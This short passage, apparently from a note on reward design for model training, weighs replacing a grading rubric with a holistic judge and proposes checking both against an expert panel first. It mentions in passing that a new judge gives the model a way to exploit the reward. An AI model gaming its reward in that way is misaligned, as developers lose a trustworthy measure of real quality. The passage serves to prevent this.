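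If a holistic judge agrees with experts no better than the rubric does, replacing the rubric with that judge adds expense and gives the model a new way to exploit the reward. A developer can check this before training by having a panel rate a few hundred answers, including some unusual ones that experts admire. If the rubric already ranks those answers as the panel does, there is little reason to replace it.
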